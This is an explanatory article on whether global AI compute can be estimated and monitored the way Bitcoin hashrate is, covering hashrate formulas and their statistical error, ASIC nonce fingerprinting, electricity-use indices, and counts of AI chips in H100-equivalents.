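# Can global AI compute be estimated and monitored the way cryptocurrency hashrate is?

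## What are hashrate and AI compute, and what would it mean to measure them?

Hashrate is the number of guesses per second that all the miners of a cryptocurrency make together. AI compute is the computing capacity of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Both come from huge numbers of specialised machines, spread over many countries and owners. Bitcoin, the best-known cryptocurrency, has a public record from which anyone can work out the hashrate. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives an average of 1,038 exahashes per second for the second half of November 2026, which is about a thousand billion billion guesses every second. AI has no such record, so estimates of the world's AI compute come from company accounts, component supply, electricity use, satellite images and customs files. Hashrate and AI compute also measure different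 things, and whether the AI estimates could become as dependable as the Bitcoin figure depends partly on that difference.

### How mining works

Bitcoin has no central bank. Its transactions are recorded in a shared ledger, the blockchain, which computers around the world copy and check. New transactions are added in batches called blocks, and the network needs a way to decide which block comes next. If each internet address had a vote, anyone who collected enough addresses could outvote everyone else. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the currency, Nakamoto based the decision on computing power instead. Whoever first solves a puzzle that can only be solved by trial and error adds the next block and collects a payment. The solution is called a proof of work. It takes a lot of computation to find but very little to check, so it is good evidence that someone's machines did that computation.

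*Mining*, a chapter of Bitcoin's developer documentation, sets out the procedure, which in outline runs as follows.

1. The miner's software collects waiting transactions into a block and adds one that pays the reward to the miner.
2. It writes an 80-byte header for the block. The header holds a fingerprint of the transactions, a reference to the previous block and a nonce, which is a number the miner can set to anything.
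3. A mining machine puts the header through a hash function, SHA-256, which turns it into a very large number. Nobody knows how to predict that number without doing the calculation.
4. If the number falls below a threshold called the target, the miner has won and sends the block out to the network. Otherwise the machine changes the nonce and hashes again.

A header allows only about four billion nonces, and a modern machine tries them all in well under a second. The software then slightly changes the payment transaction, which alters the fingerprint and gives the machine a new header. Checking a winning header takes a single hash.

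*The Signal and the Nonce Redux* (Helmy, 2020) compares mining to drawing marbles from a bag that holds an enormous number of blue ones and very few gold ones. Outsiders can measure hashrate for the same reason that an onlooker can estimate how many marbles have been drawn: the proportion of gold marbles is public, and everyone shows the gold ones they draw.

The proportion of gold marbles corresponds to the difficulty, which sets how many guesses a block takes on average. Bitcoin resets it every 2,016 blocks, about two weeks, to keep blocks an average of ten minutes apart. In the period ending 27 November 2026, blocks came every 9 minutes 18 seconds on average, so the difficulty rose by 7.61%.

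A lone miner may wait a very long time to find a block, so miners join pools, which combine their guesses and split the rewards. To see who is contributing, a pool sets an easier target than the network's and pays for every hash that meets it. If the pool's target is a hundred times easier, its members will submit about a hundred such hashes for each real block, and each hash earns a hundredth of the payout.

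Since 2008, Bitcoin miners have moved from ordinary computer processors to graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, and then to ASICs, chips designed for one kind of task. A Bitcoin ASIC computes only SHA-256. By 2020, Helmy wrote, ASICs supplied virtually all of the network's computing power.

### What AI chips do

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built to do vast numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's chips descend from graphics processors and are still called GPUs. Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) also design their own. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that publishes some of the most detailed estimates of AI compute. Operators mount the chips in servers, put the servers in racks, and install the racks by the thousand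 in data centres.

AI chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by processing large amounts of data and gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question or generate a picture.

One Bitcoin hash is as good as another, whoever computes it and on whatever machine, so hashes add up without any trouble. AI chips differ widely in speed and in what they do well, and adding them up takes a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, defines it this way:

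H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak figures come from specification sheets, and chips in use can fall well short of them. The formula therefore gives the chips' capacity, which is what they could do if they all ran at their peak rate.

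### Sold, installed, running, working

Suppose a company has bought 1,000 AI chips. It has put 800 of them into racks, 700 are switched on and busy this afternoon, and those 700 are getting through calculations at half their rated speed. The company's compute is then 1,000 chips, or 800, or 700, or the work of 350, depending on who is asking. (The word "utilisation" covers two of the gaps. It can mean the share of installed chips, or of their time, in use, and it can mean the fraction of peak speed that busy chips reach.)

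Most published totals of AI compute count chips sold. Epoch AI's database is meant to cover chips that have been delivered and are ready for installation, including those not yet switched on, and it does not subtract retired chips. Retirements probably matter little so far, because Epoch AI puts a chip's working life at three to six years and sales have grown so fast that recent chips make up most of the stock.

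The wait between delivery and use matters more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million were operating at that date if chips take three months to go into service, and about 12 million if they take six. The gap is wide because the stock tripled in 2025, so the last three months of deliveries made up about a quarter of it and the last six months about two fifths.

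Nobody outside the industry knows the true delay between a chip's sale and its use. In May 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported a gap of about three months between receiving chips and earning money from them, which it had cut to weeks by the end of the year. But a chipmaker may book a sale earlier, when a server manufacturer takes the chip and before a data centre receives it. Chips may also sit unused after delivery. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on chips the company could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power.

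Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales database (the ranges Epoch gives a 90% chance of containing the true value) span a factor of about two. The drop from 20 million to 12 million is a factor of 1.7. Treating a sales figure as a count of working chips can therefore cause an error nearly as large as the full width of the interval, and the error is always an overestimate.

Hashrate is at the other end of the sequence. It is an estimate of work done, calculated from the blocks that miners' machines found by making guesses. Because a mining machine does only one task and normally runs at close to full speed whenever it is on, hashrate is also a fair measure of the capacity running at the time.

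Hashrate falls when miners switch off their machines, as it did during a storm in January 2026. Gizmodo's *How Winter Storm Fern Slowed Down the Bitcoin Network* (2026) reports that it dropped from just over 1,000 exahashes per second on a Friday to around 687 on the Sunday, as American miners shut down their equipment. Blocks arrive at random, so estimates over a day or two are noisy, but a fall of nearly a third is too large to be explained by chance. Separately, Luxor, a mining pool, said that its users had cut their power consumption by around half because electricity had become so expensive. A count of mining machines sold would not have changed, because the machines were still there.

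The same episode shows that hashrate misses idle machines. An ASIC that is sitting in a warehouse, or that its owner has switched off to save on electricity, leaves no trace in the blocks. Counting all the mining machines that exist would require sales and shipment records, which analysts of AI chips also use.

### Estimation and monitoring

Estimating a quantity means inferring it from the available evidence, and most of the evidence on AI chips was produced for other purposes. For example, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips Nvidia has sold by dividing the revenue Nvidia reports to investors by likely chip prices. Monitoring means tracking the quantity continuously, with methods meant to work even when someone is trying to hide it.

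Hiding chips makes compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, compared with about twice for estimates of ordinary sales. The smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's total compute.

Estimating Bitcoin's hashrate comes closer to monitoring, since a new block arrives about every ten minutes and a miner who keeps a winning block secret forgoes the reward. This gives miners a strong reason to publish, but only if they are mining for money.

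A monitor of AI compute might want to know any of six things:

- The total: how much capacity exists, or is running.
- Its growth. The capacity sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page that collects the group's findings.
- Its location. The same page, drawing on customs records, puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.
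- The owner. Google alone owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.
- The user, who is often somebody else. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use, and Epoch AI lists the Colossus 1 data centre with SpaceXAI as its owner and Anthropic as its user.
- The purpose. Meta's chips train large models, but they also choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram, and in mid-2025 outside analysts thought the split was about even.

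Analysts can estimate Bitcoin's total hashrate and its growth well from the blocks, but the blocks are much less useful for working out where the mining hardware is and who owns it. The hardware's purpose is rarely in question, because a chip that can only compute SHA-256 has few other uses. An AI chip, by contrast, can switch from ranking advertisements to training a new model without any change visible to outsiders.

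Different people need different items on this list. Researchers mostly want the total and its growth, since computing power is one of the main inputs to AI progress, and a figure within a factor of two is often good enough. Officials who administer export controls need to know where chips go and who ends up with them. One US rule on exports to China depends on whether a sale would divert chips from US customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that the rule provides no method for deciding this. Any method would need figures for unsold stock and factory capacity as well as sales.

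Grid planners care about which machines are running and when. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026) reports that the Texas grid operator cut its live forecast of electricity demand by 13% during the January storm, and that its chairman later said some data centres and cryptocurrency miners had voluntarily reduced their use. A planner who knew only how many chips had been sold in Texas could not have predicted that reduction.

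People who propose limits on AI development need the measurement that is hardest to make. Several governments already impose duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of computation to train. Checking whether a developer has crossed such a threshold requires knowing how much computation it used to train a particular model, which cannot be worked out from the total number of chips sold worldwide.

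## How is hashrate worked out from the blocks themselves?

Miners publish only their winning guesses, but the difficulty determines how many guesses a win takes on average. The rate of guessing can therefore be worked out from the number of blocks and the time they took. *Estimation of Miner Hash Rates and Consensus on Blockchains (draft)* (2017) describes this as treating the whole network like one miner who reports only after finding a block.

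### The formula

A guess wins if its hash is below the target, L, and for practical purposes every hash from 0 to 2^256 − 1 is equally likely. Each guess therefore has an L ÷ 2^256 chance of winning, so a block takes 2^256 ÷ L guesses on average (Bowden, Keeler and colleagues, 2018, *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain*).

Difficulty, D, expresses the same thing in smaller numbers. It is the easiest target the network allows, about 2^224, divided by the current target. Putting L = 2^224 ÷ D into the average gives:

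average hashes per block = D × 2^32

The factor 2^32 is about 4.3 billion. To get the hashrate over any period, add up the expected hashes for all the blocks in it and divide by the time:

hashrate ≈ sum of (D × 2^32) for every block ÷ seconds elapsed

Since 27 November 2026 the difficulty has been 145.09 trillion. A block at that difficulty takes about 6.23 × 10^23 hashes on average. If blocks come every ten minutes, the network makes 1,038.6 exahashes (1.04 × 10^21 hashes) per second.

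That example assumes ten minutes per block, but a proper estimate uses the time the blocks actually took. According to BTC Mining Markets, miners found 2,016 blocks at a difficulty of 134.82 trillion between 14 and 27 November, taking 13 days and 14 minutes, or 1,124,040 seconds. The expected work is 1.167 × 10^27 hashes, and dividing it by that time gives 1,038.5 exahashes per second.

The two answers agree because of how the network resets the difficulty. After every 2,016 blocks, it scales the difficulty so that the same hashrate would have produced those blocks in exactly two weeks. Each new difficulty is therefore proportional to the previous period's average hashrate, with a trillion of difficulty corresponding to about 7.16 exahashes per second, so past difficulties can be converted to past hashrates. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak*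 (2026) gives a record high of 155.97 trillion in October 2025 and a low of 124.93 trillion in June 2026. Those convert to about 1,116 and 894 exahashes per second, averaged over the roughly two weeks before each reset.

### How much luck is in the estimate

On 26 November 2026 the network went 98 minutes without a block, as EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) reports. For that one block, the formula gives a hashrate of 98 exahashes per second, less than a tenth of the real figure. When blocks come roughly every nine minutes, chance alone produces a gap that long about once in 40,000 blocks, or once every eight months, so a mass shutdown isn't needed to explain this one.

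Gaps vary this much because the guesses are independent. A thousand failures do not bring the next success any closer, so the expected wait for a block is the same whether the last one came a second ago or an hour ago. These waiting times follow an exponential distribution, and the number of blocks in a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution. The same is true when many miners work in parallel. *Entropy-Based Evidence for Bitcoin's Discrete Time Mechanism* (2026) explains that the first success among many independent exponential waits is itself exponential, with a rate equal to the sum of the separate rates.

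In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so if the expected number of blocks is N, the standard deviation is √N and the relative error of a hashrate estimate is about 1/√N. A day has about 144 blocks, which gives an error of 8%. The error falls to 3% over a week and 1.5% over thirty days. Halving the error requires four times as many blocks.

For the 2,016 blocks of late November, the error is 2.2%, or about 23 exahashes per second either way. The estimate was 7.6% higher than the average of 965 exahashes per second for the preceding 2,016 blocks. Chance affects both estimates, and would produce a difference that large about one time in fifty if the hashrate had stayed the same. Miners probably did switch on more machines, but the true increase could easily have been 4% or 10%.

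The Poisson model is an approximation. Bowden and colleagues tested it on about 464,000 blocks mined from the end of 2009 to November 2017 and firmly rejected it. Hashrate had been growing, so block arrivals tended to speed up between difficulty resets, and they averaged 6.4 an hour instead of the intended six. Each new difficulty also depends on how lucky miners were in the previous period. A new block also takes some seconds to reach other miners, which makes very short gaps between blocks rarer than the model predicts.

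With that much data, a test can detect tiny departures from an exponential distribution, and these are small. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, and from October 2014 to November 2017 the gaps between blocks had a mean of 575.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 567.3 seconds. 1/√N is therefore good enough for calculating the error of a weekly estimate.

### Bitcoin Core's command

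Bitcoin Core, the reference software for running a Bitcoin node, has a command called getnetworkhashps that estimates the network's hashrate. coblee (2013) proposed it in *Add getnetworkhashps to get the estimated network hashrate* as a tool for miners and pools. Another developer, sipa, asked for a more accurate calculation, which takes the chain's total expected work at two points and divides the difference by the time between them, as in the formula above.

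The developers also argued about how many blocks to use. The first version counted from the last difficulty change, and gmaxwell objected that anyone who ran it just after a change would get "some insane random number". They settled on the last 120 blocks, which cover about 20 hours and give an error of 9%. Bitcoin Core's official documentation, *getnetworkhashps (26.0.0 RPC)*, still lists the original window as an option.

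Twelve years later zawy, a participant in a developers' forum, pointed out that the command overestimates the hashrate by a factor of N/(N − 1) on average. It looks back over a fixed number of blocks, N, and divides by the time they took, which is random. If the blocks happen to take half as long as expected, the estimate doubles, but if they take 50% longer, it falls by only a third, so the errors don't cancel.

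In the thread *Correcting the error in getnetworkhashrateps* (2025), sipa at first disagreed, then worked through the mathematics and confirmed that multiplying the estimate by (N − 1)/N removes the bias. Counting the blocks found in a fixed time, such as the last seven days, also avoids the bias. sipa showed that this method needs no correction even if hashrate and difficulty change during the week. Without the correction, an estimate from only two blocks is on average twice what it should be. The bias is 0.8% for the default 120 blocks, compared with a 9% error from luck, and 0.1% for a week's worth of blocks.

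Elapsed time is also unreliable because the formula depends on block timestamps, which come from miners' own clocks. Nodes reject a timestamp that is no later than the median of the previous eleven blocks, or more than two hours ahead of the network's time, but miners can choose any time within those limits. *(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps* (2018) reports that timestamps are accurate only to within hours. Bowden and colleagues found that 13,618 of the first 500,000 blocks had a timestamp earlier than the previous block's, by more than ten minutes in about 1,000 cases. They suspect that some miners change the time on purpose because, like changing the nonce, it gives a machine a new header to hash.

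*比特币 RPC 命令「getnetworkhashps」* (coshinen, 2018) annotates code that guards against such cases by dividing by the gap between the earliest and latest timestamps in the window, whichever blocks they belong to. coblee had doubted that this was worth the trouble, since the choice hardly matters with enough blocks. The arithmetic supports that view, because only the timestamps at the two ends of the window matter. A two-hour error at one end distorts a one-day estimate by about 8% and a one-week estimate by about 1%.

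### Lopp's tests

In *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?* (2023), the Bitcoin researcher Jameson Lopp ran getnetworkhashps at block 784,978 with six different windows. The third column shows the error expected from luck.

| Blocks in window | Approximate time | Error from luck (1/√N) | Lopp's estimate (exahashes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 100% | 4,470 |
| 5 | 50 minutes | 45% | 375 |
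| 10 | 100 minutes | 32% | 334 |
| 100 | 17 hours | 10% | 332 |
| 1,000 | 1 week | 3% | 342 |
| 10,000 | 10 weeks | 1% | 322 |

The real hashrate was around 350. The one-block figure is far higher because the formula gives a higher hashrate for a shorter wait, and this block must have arrived less than a minute after the previous one. In the 1,000 blocks that Lopp examined, some one-block estimates were more than 500 times too high.

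The estimate from 10,000 blocks is the least affected by luck, but it is still too low. A ten-week average reflects the hashrate in the middle of that period, and miners had kept adding machines since then. The best window is therefore long enough to reduce noise but short enough to limit this lag.

Websites average over different periods, often without saying which, so they publish conflicting figures and sometimes report a lucky day as a real rise in hashrate. Laroche's *What Is Bitcoin’s Hashrate and How Is Bitcoin's Hashrate Calculated?* cites raw estimates that rose from 147 to 247 exahashes per second within a week in February 2022, when the two-week average was about 200. Luck alone doesn't usually move daily figures that much, so some machines may have gone offline and come back, but a daily figure can't distinguish luck from a real change.

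All these estimates come from the same blocks, so comparing them with each other cannot show whether they are right. Lopp therefore checked them against figures from mining pools. A pool can measure its own hashrate much more accurately because its members also submit hashes that meet an easier target than a block requires, in order to get paid. When Lopp made the table, the pools reported a total of 362 exahashes per second, while the weekly estimates ranged from 340 to 350.

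Lopp's *Hunting the Real Bitcoin Network Hashrate* makes a longer comparison, using figures that Braiins, a mining pool, had collected from every pool's website every few minutes for about two years. The first year's totals were plainly too low, probably because some pools were missing, so Lopp discarded them, leaving a little under a year of data. The table shows the average gap between the block-based estimates and the pools' total, alongside the average gap that luck alone should produce, about 0.8/√N.

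| Window | Average error in Lopp's test | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| 120 blocks (Bitcoin Core's default) | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 1 day | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| 3 days | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| 7 days | 3.8% | 2.5% |

Over short windows, the measured gaps match the theoretical ones almost exactly. This is good evidence for the formula and some evidence that the pools reported honestly, since large errors in their reports would have made the measured gaps larger than the theoretical ones. Over longer windows, the measured gaps are larger than chance alone would produce, as expected since hashrate was rising and the estimates lagged behind it. The error stopped shrinking once the window reached about 1,120 blocks, or just under eight days.

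Lopp then blended ten windows, which cut the average error to 3.4%. Part of the gain came from mostly ignoring short-term estimates that were lower than the long-term one. In a talk, *Hunting for Bitcoin's real hashrate*, Lopp argued that hashrate generally goes up, so a falling estimate is "almost always wrong". That assumption was reasonable in 2022 and 2023 but would have been a poor one in 2026, when the seven-day average in late November was 8% lower than a year earlier.

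Another weakness of the test, which more data would not fix, is that nobody outside a pool can verify what the pool reports. Lopp had to assume that the pools reported honestly, that no two of them counted the same machines, and that Braiins had recorded everything correctly.

### Why the method works

The calculation depends on three facts about Bitcoin, and a comparable public measure of AI computing would need a substitute for each.

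Miners publish the blocks they find without a regulator having to make them, because they are paid only for published blocks. The reward for a block is a transaction inside that block, so it is worth nothing until the rest of the network accepts the block. In late November 2026 the reward was 3.125 bitcoins, or about $187,000, plus a little in fees.

Faking the proof takes as much hashing as doing the work. One block is weak evidence of the hashrate, since a miner might find it on the first guess, but luck averages out quickly. If the network were really doing a fifth less hashing than a weekly estimate indicates, miners would have needed luck seven standard deviations above the average to find that week's 1,008 blocks, which in practice never happens. Anyone can check a block, so it doesn't matter who passed it on. Proof of work doesn't guarantee that the timestamps are accurate, but an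 observer can run a node and record when each block arrives.

One formula also covers every machine, because every hash has the same chance of winning, set by the public difficulty. For the same reason, the total doesn't show which machine models are running or how much electricity they use, so analysts have to work those out by other means.

### What the blocks leave out

A fall in hashrate could mean that miners have scrapped machines or only switched them off, and the difference mattered at the end of 2026. On 23 November, miners earned $29.36 per petahash per day (a petahash is a thousandth of an exahash). By 6 December that had fallen below $20, according to *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026), and some machines were losing money. If their owners switch them off, hashrate will fall, although most of the machines could be running again the same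 day.

Blocks don't record where they were mined either. In June 2025 hashrate estimates dropped sharply, and some commentators blamed disruption in Iran. TheEnergyMag's *bitcoin hashrate misconception* (2025) argues that they had misread noisy one-day data, and that the real part of the fall came mostly from American miners, who often shut down in summer when the grid is under strain. Its evidence is that the steepest drop was at Foundry USA, a pool that is subject to American sanctions rules and so unlikely to serve Iranian miners. The argument is plausible, but it depends on knowing something about the pool, because a shutdown in Texas and one in Iran would have the same effect on the number and timing of blocks.

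Many blocks identify the pool that found them, because pools often write their names into the payment transaction. *Recovering pre-2015 Bitcoin stale blocks from merged-mined chains* (2026) attributes 88.5% of the lost blocks it recovered to named pools. But a pool's name doesn't identify who owns the machines in it.

Some hashing also leaves no block in the chain, so the formula slightly underestimates the total. If two miners find blocks at nearly the same moment, the network keeps one and drops the other, called a stale block. The search for lost blocks recovered 1,089 of these from the records of other currencies, mainly Namecoin, whose miners could reuse their Bitcoin hashes. Miners also waste effort in the seconds before they hear of a new block. Bowden and colleagues' most detailed model fitted the data up to 2017 best with a typical delay of about ten seconds, which implies a loss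 of roughly 2%.

Mistakes have the same effect. 0xB10C's *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* describes how AntPool and several associated pools spent about 35 seconds trying to mine a block that the network would have rejected. Their machines ran at full speed throughout, but none of those hashes could have produced a valid block.

Miners can also hold back work deliberately. In selfish mining, a group keeps its new blocks secret so that its rivals waste effort on blocks that the network will later discard. The group must eventually publish its blocks to collect the rewards, and the estimate then includes its work but not the rivals' discarded work. If a miner built a private chain and never released it, that hashing would never appear in the estimate.

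## How do analysts tell which machines are mining and how much power they use?

The power a mining network draws depends on how fast it hashes and how much energy each hash takes:

power (watts) = hashrate (terahashes per second) × energy use of the machines (joules per terahash) × an allowance for cooling and other overheads

Analysts can calculate the hashrate from the blocks, but the energy used per terahash (a trillion hashes) is harder to determine because it varies widely between machines and changes quickly. *Bitmain's S19 Bitcoin Miners Account for Bulk of Network Hashrate* (Gkritsi, 2023) reports that the average Bitcoin machine used an estimated 89.3 joules per terahash in July 2018 and 33.6 in June 2023. Using the 2018 figure in June 2023 would have overestimated the network's power use by a factor of 2.7.

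Analysts therefore need to know the mix of machines. They have tried to infer it from patterns the machines leave in the blocks, the economics of mining and manufacturers' sales, and more recently they have asked the miners.

### Stripes in the nonces

Every nonce has the same chance of winning, so a chart of the winning nonces over time should look random. But in January 2019 a Twitter user, @100TrillionUSD, posted a chart showing four bands where winning nonces were scarce, beginning around the start of 2016.

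BitMEX's *The Mystery Of The Bitcoin Nonce Pattern* split the chart by mining pool and found the bands much clearer in some pools than in others. It tentatively attributed them to AsicBoost, a shortcut that saves some of the work of hashing. Later in 2019, *The Signal and the Nonce*, by the data company Coin Metrics, still had no explanation for Bitcoin's bands.

It did find a suggestive pattern in another cryptocurrency, Ethereum. One binary digit of Ethereum's winning nonces had been 0 about half the time, as it should be, until mid-March 2018, when zeros became more common. In April Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, announced the first publicly known ASIC for Ethereum. In mid-July, when the first deliveries were due, the zeros became more common still, but only in two large pools, both run from China. The timing suggests that somebody was already mining with the new chips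 before Bitmain announced them. (Coin Metrics saw similar traces of unannounced chips on the currency Monero.)

In April 2020 Helmy, writing for Coin Metrics, traced Bitcoin's stripes to two Bitmain products, the Antminer S7 and S9. The stripes became clear in late 2015, just after buyers received the first S7s. They narrowed in late 2016 as the S9 took over, and faded when miners moved on to the S17. They were sharpest in pools with ties to Bitmain. AsicBoost fits the dates poorly, because the stripes are clearly visible between August 2017, when its hidden form became impractical, and October 2018, when firmware for its open form came out.

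The S7 and S9 apparently skipped certain nonces, probably as a side effect of Bitmain's optimisations. Skipping has almost no effect on a miner's output, because the remaining nonces are just as likely to produce a valid block and the machine only needs a new header slightly sooner.

### From stripes to market shares

Suppose a network has two types of machine. Type A tries every nonce, while type B skips a band covering a fifth of the range. If all the machines were type A, about 200 of every 1,000 winning nonces would fall in the band. An analyst counts 80 winning nonces in the band across 1,000 blocks.

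Type A must have found all 80. Since only a fifth of type A's wins fall in the band, it must have found about 400 blocks in total. Type B found the other 600 and so has 60% of the hashrate. In general:

share of type B = 1 − (fraction of winning nonces in the band ÷ fraction of the range the band covers)

The count of 80 could easily have been 9 higher or lower by chance, which would move type B's share by more than four percentage points. Over 30 days, the period that Coin Metrics' *Hardware Hash Rate* series cover, there are about 4,300 blocks and the error falls to two points. The shares of rare machines are harder to estimate. If type B had 3% of the hashrate, the analyst would expect 194 nonces in the band instead of 200, but chance alone moves that count by about 12.

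With more than two types of machine, the analyst needs the nonce pattern of each type and looks for the mixture that best matches the blocks. Analysts can't distinguish machines with the same pattern, so the published figures are for families of related models.

Helmy (2020) applied this to the S7 and S9 in *The Half-Time Show*. The S7 family peaked at about 61% of the hashrate in May 2016, and the S9 family at about 78% in May 2018. The Block's *Antminer S9s produce around 23% of bitcoin's current hash rate* reported that the S9 estimate had fallen to 23% by early May 2020. Earlier industry guesses that year were about 50% from an equipment broker in January and 20 to 25% from a Chinese investment fund in March.

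Two weeks later, the S9 estimate was back up to 32%. Helmy concluded that owners had switched old machines back on because Bitcoin's price had recovered and China's rainy season had made hydroelectric power cheap. Second-hand S9s were selling for $20 to $80, compared with about $3,000 when new.

The calculation assumed that S7s and S9s never try a nonce in their own bands and that all other machines try nonces evenly. Helmy also set the edges of the bands by hand. The estimates are noisy. They give the S9 a small share of the hashrate in 2015, the year before Bitmain released it. Bitmain may have been testing prototypes, but this could easily be an error.

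Coin Metrics' 2023 paper *The Signal & The Nonce* used data from real machines instead of arguing from release dates. The analysts could see which nonces a model tried rather than infer it from when a stripe appeared. In a summary of the paper, *The Signal & the Nonce, Reimagined*, Helmy, Nuzzi and colleagues write that the overwhelming majority of ASICs leave an identifiable pattern, so the method could cover every major model.

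In June 2023, three Bitmain models accounted for 76% of the hashrate: the S19j Pro (34.3%), the S19 (28.1%) and the S19 XP (13.7%). The M50, a newer machine from Bitmain's rival MicroBT, was too rare to detect. The estimates are unreliable for such models, according to passages from the paper quoted in No BS Bitcoin's *Tracing ASIC Fingerprints to Reshape Our Understanding of Bitcoin Mining*.

The analysts estimated power use by multiplying each model's share by the energy use its manufacturer specifies. This step is weaker than the fingerprinting because owners can run a machine faster or slower than its specification, often by replacing its firmware, the software that controls the chips. The nonces don't reveal this tuning, even when they correctly identify a machine as an S19. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) describes a 2024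 survey of mining firms in which only 44.4% of machines, weighted by hashrate, ran their manufacturer's firmware.

### The Cambridge index

The best-known estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use, the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, is based on mining profitability. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance launched it in 2019, building on an approach by the engineer Marc Bevand. The index assumes that miners switch off a machine once its electricity costs more than it earns, so the machines still running must use less than a certain amount of energy per hash.

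The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* assumes that electricity costs miners 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. On 23 November 2026, mining at one petahash (1,000 terahashes) per second earned $29.36 a day. At the assumed price, that would buy 587 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 24.5-kilowatt load all day. A machine therefore covered its electricity bill only if it used less than 24.5 joules per terahash. By 6 December, income had fallen below $20 a day, which lowered the limit to under 17 joules per terahash.

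Cambridge keeps a list of more than 100 ASIC models. Each day, it finds the models below the limit and uses them to make three estimates. It averages the limit over 14 days because miners don't react immediately.

- The lower estimate assumes that everyone uses the most efficient machine on the list and loses only 1% to overheads.
- The upper estimate assumes that everyone uses the least efficient machine that still makes money, with overheads of 20%.
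- The best guess assumes a mixture of the profitable machines, with overheads of 10%.

The lower and upper estimates can be very far apart. Suppose a network runs at 1,000 exahashes per second, the most efficient machine uses 12 joules per terahash, and the least efficient profitable machine just breaks even. On 23 November the range would have been 12 to 29 gigawatts. Two weeks later, with the same hashrate, the upper estimate would have been 20 gigawatts, only because miners' income had dropped. The two estimates are useful as bounds, but nobody believes either, so the index depends on the mix of machines Cambridge chooses for its best guess.

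That choice has changed several times. At first Cambridge gave every profitable model an equal share of the hashrate. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Change Log* records that it began using Coin Metrics' nonce-based estimates of the S7 and S9 shares in July 2021 and stopped in May 2022. The nonce method had come to give old machines a larger share than seemed likely. The 2023 paper may explain why. If almost every ASIC leaves a pattern, the method was wrong to assume that all other machines try nonces evenly, and the error would have mattered more as new models replaced the S9.

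Assuming equal shares had a similar fault when mining was very profitable. In 2021 Bitcoin's price was so high that even very inefficient machines made money, so the index gave old models as much weight as new ones. In the model for December 2017, another boom, most devices were Bitmain machines from 2013 and 2014. Yet after China banned mining in 2021, miners elsewhere ran so short of space that they left brand-new machines in warehouses, so they are unlikely to have filled their racks with old ones.

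In August 2023 Cambridge changed the weights. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, sets out the evidence, which came from two places.

The first was US customs data, in which importers recorded the weight of the mining equipment they brought in between March 2022 and March 2023. Neumueller converted kilograms into hashrate using the specifications of recent machines from Canaan, another manufacturer, and got 56 exahashes per second. Dividing by the US share of world mining, about 38%, gave 147 exahashes per second for the world. The real hashrate rose by 131 over the same period, so new machines could account for all of the growth. The match is encouraging but rough, because the US share came from older data and some of the machines had probably not been switched on by March 2023.

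Canaan's sales accounts also indicated how old the machines were likely to be. Machines less than a year old at the end of 2021 made up 44.8% of the hashrate Canaan sold from 2017 to 2021. Their share of the network was 12.1% in the old index and is 20.9% in the new one. Machines less than three years old make up roughly three-quarters of the total in both the new index and Canaan's accounts, compared with 59% in the old index. Neumueller kept the adjustment cautious because Canaan made less than a fifth of the world's mining machines, and because a machine sold in 2021 may not have been running by the end of the year.

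In the revised index, a model of mining machine counts fully when it is new and loses a fifth of its original weight each year, reaching zero after five years. Each model enters the index two months after its release, to allow for delivery. The revision lowered the estimate for 2021 from 104.0 to 89.0 terawatt-hours and the one for 2022 from 105.3 to 95.5, but hardly changed those for earlier years. The Block's *JPMorgan lowers bitcoin mining cost estimate following CBECI revision* (2023) reports that, a week after the revision, the bank cut its estimate of the cost of producing one bitcoin from $21,000 to $18,000.

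### Manufacturers' sales

In 2018 the three largest makers of mining machines, Bitmain, Canaan and Ebang, all applied to sell shares to the public, which required them to publish details of their business. Stoll, Klaaßen and Gallersdörfer (2018) used these documents in *The Carbon Footprint of Bitcoin* to estimate that Bitmain's machines supplied 76% of the hashrate in November 2018 and that Canaan's and Ebang's supplied 12% each.

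They combined those shares with the efficiency of each company's machines. To estimate overheads, they used data from Slushpool, a pool that published the hashrate of its individual members. Large miners contributed about 65% of the pool's hashrate, medium ones 27% and small ones 8%. They assigned each group a typical overhead, which gave an average of 11%. This assumed that Slushpool, which made up 11% of the network, was like the rest.

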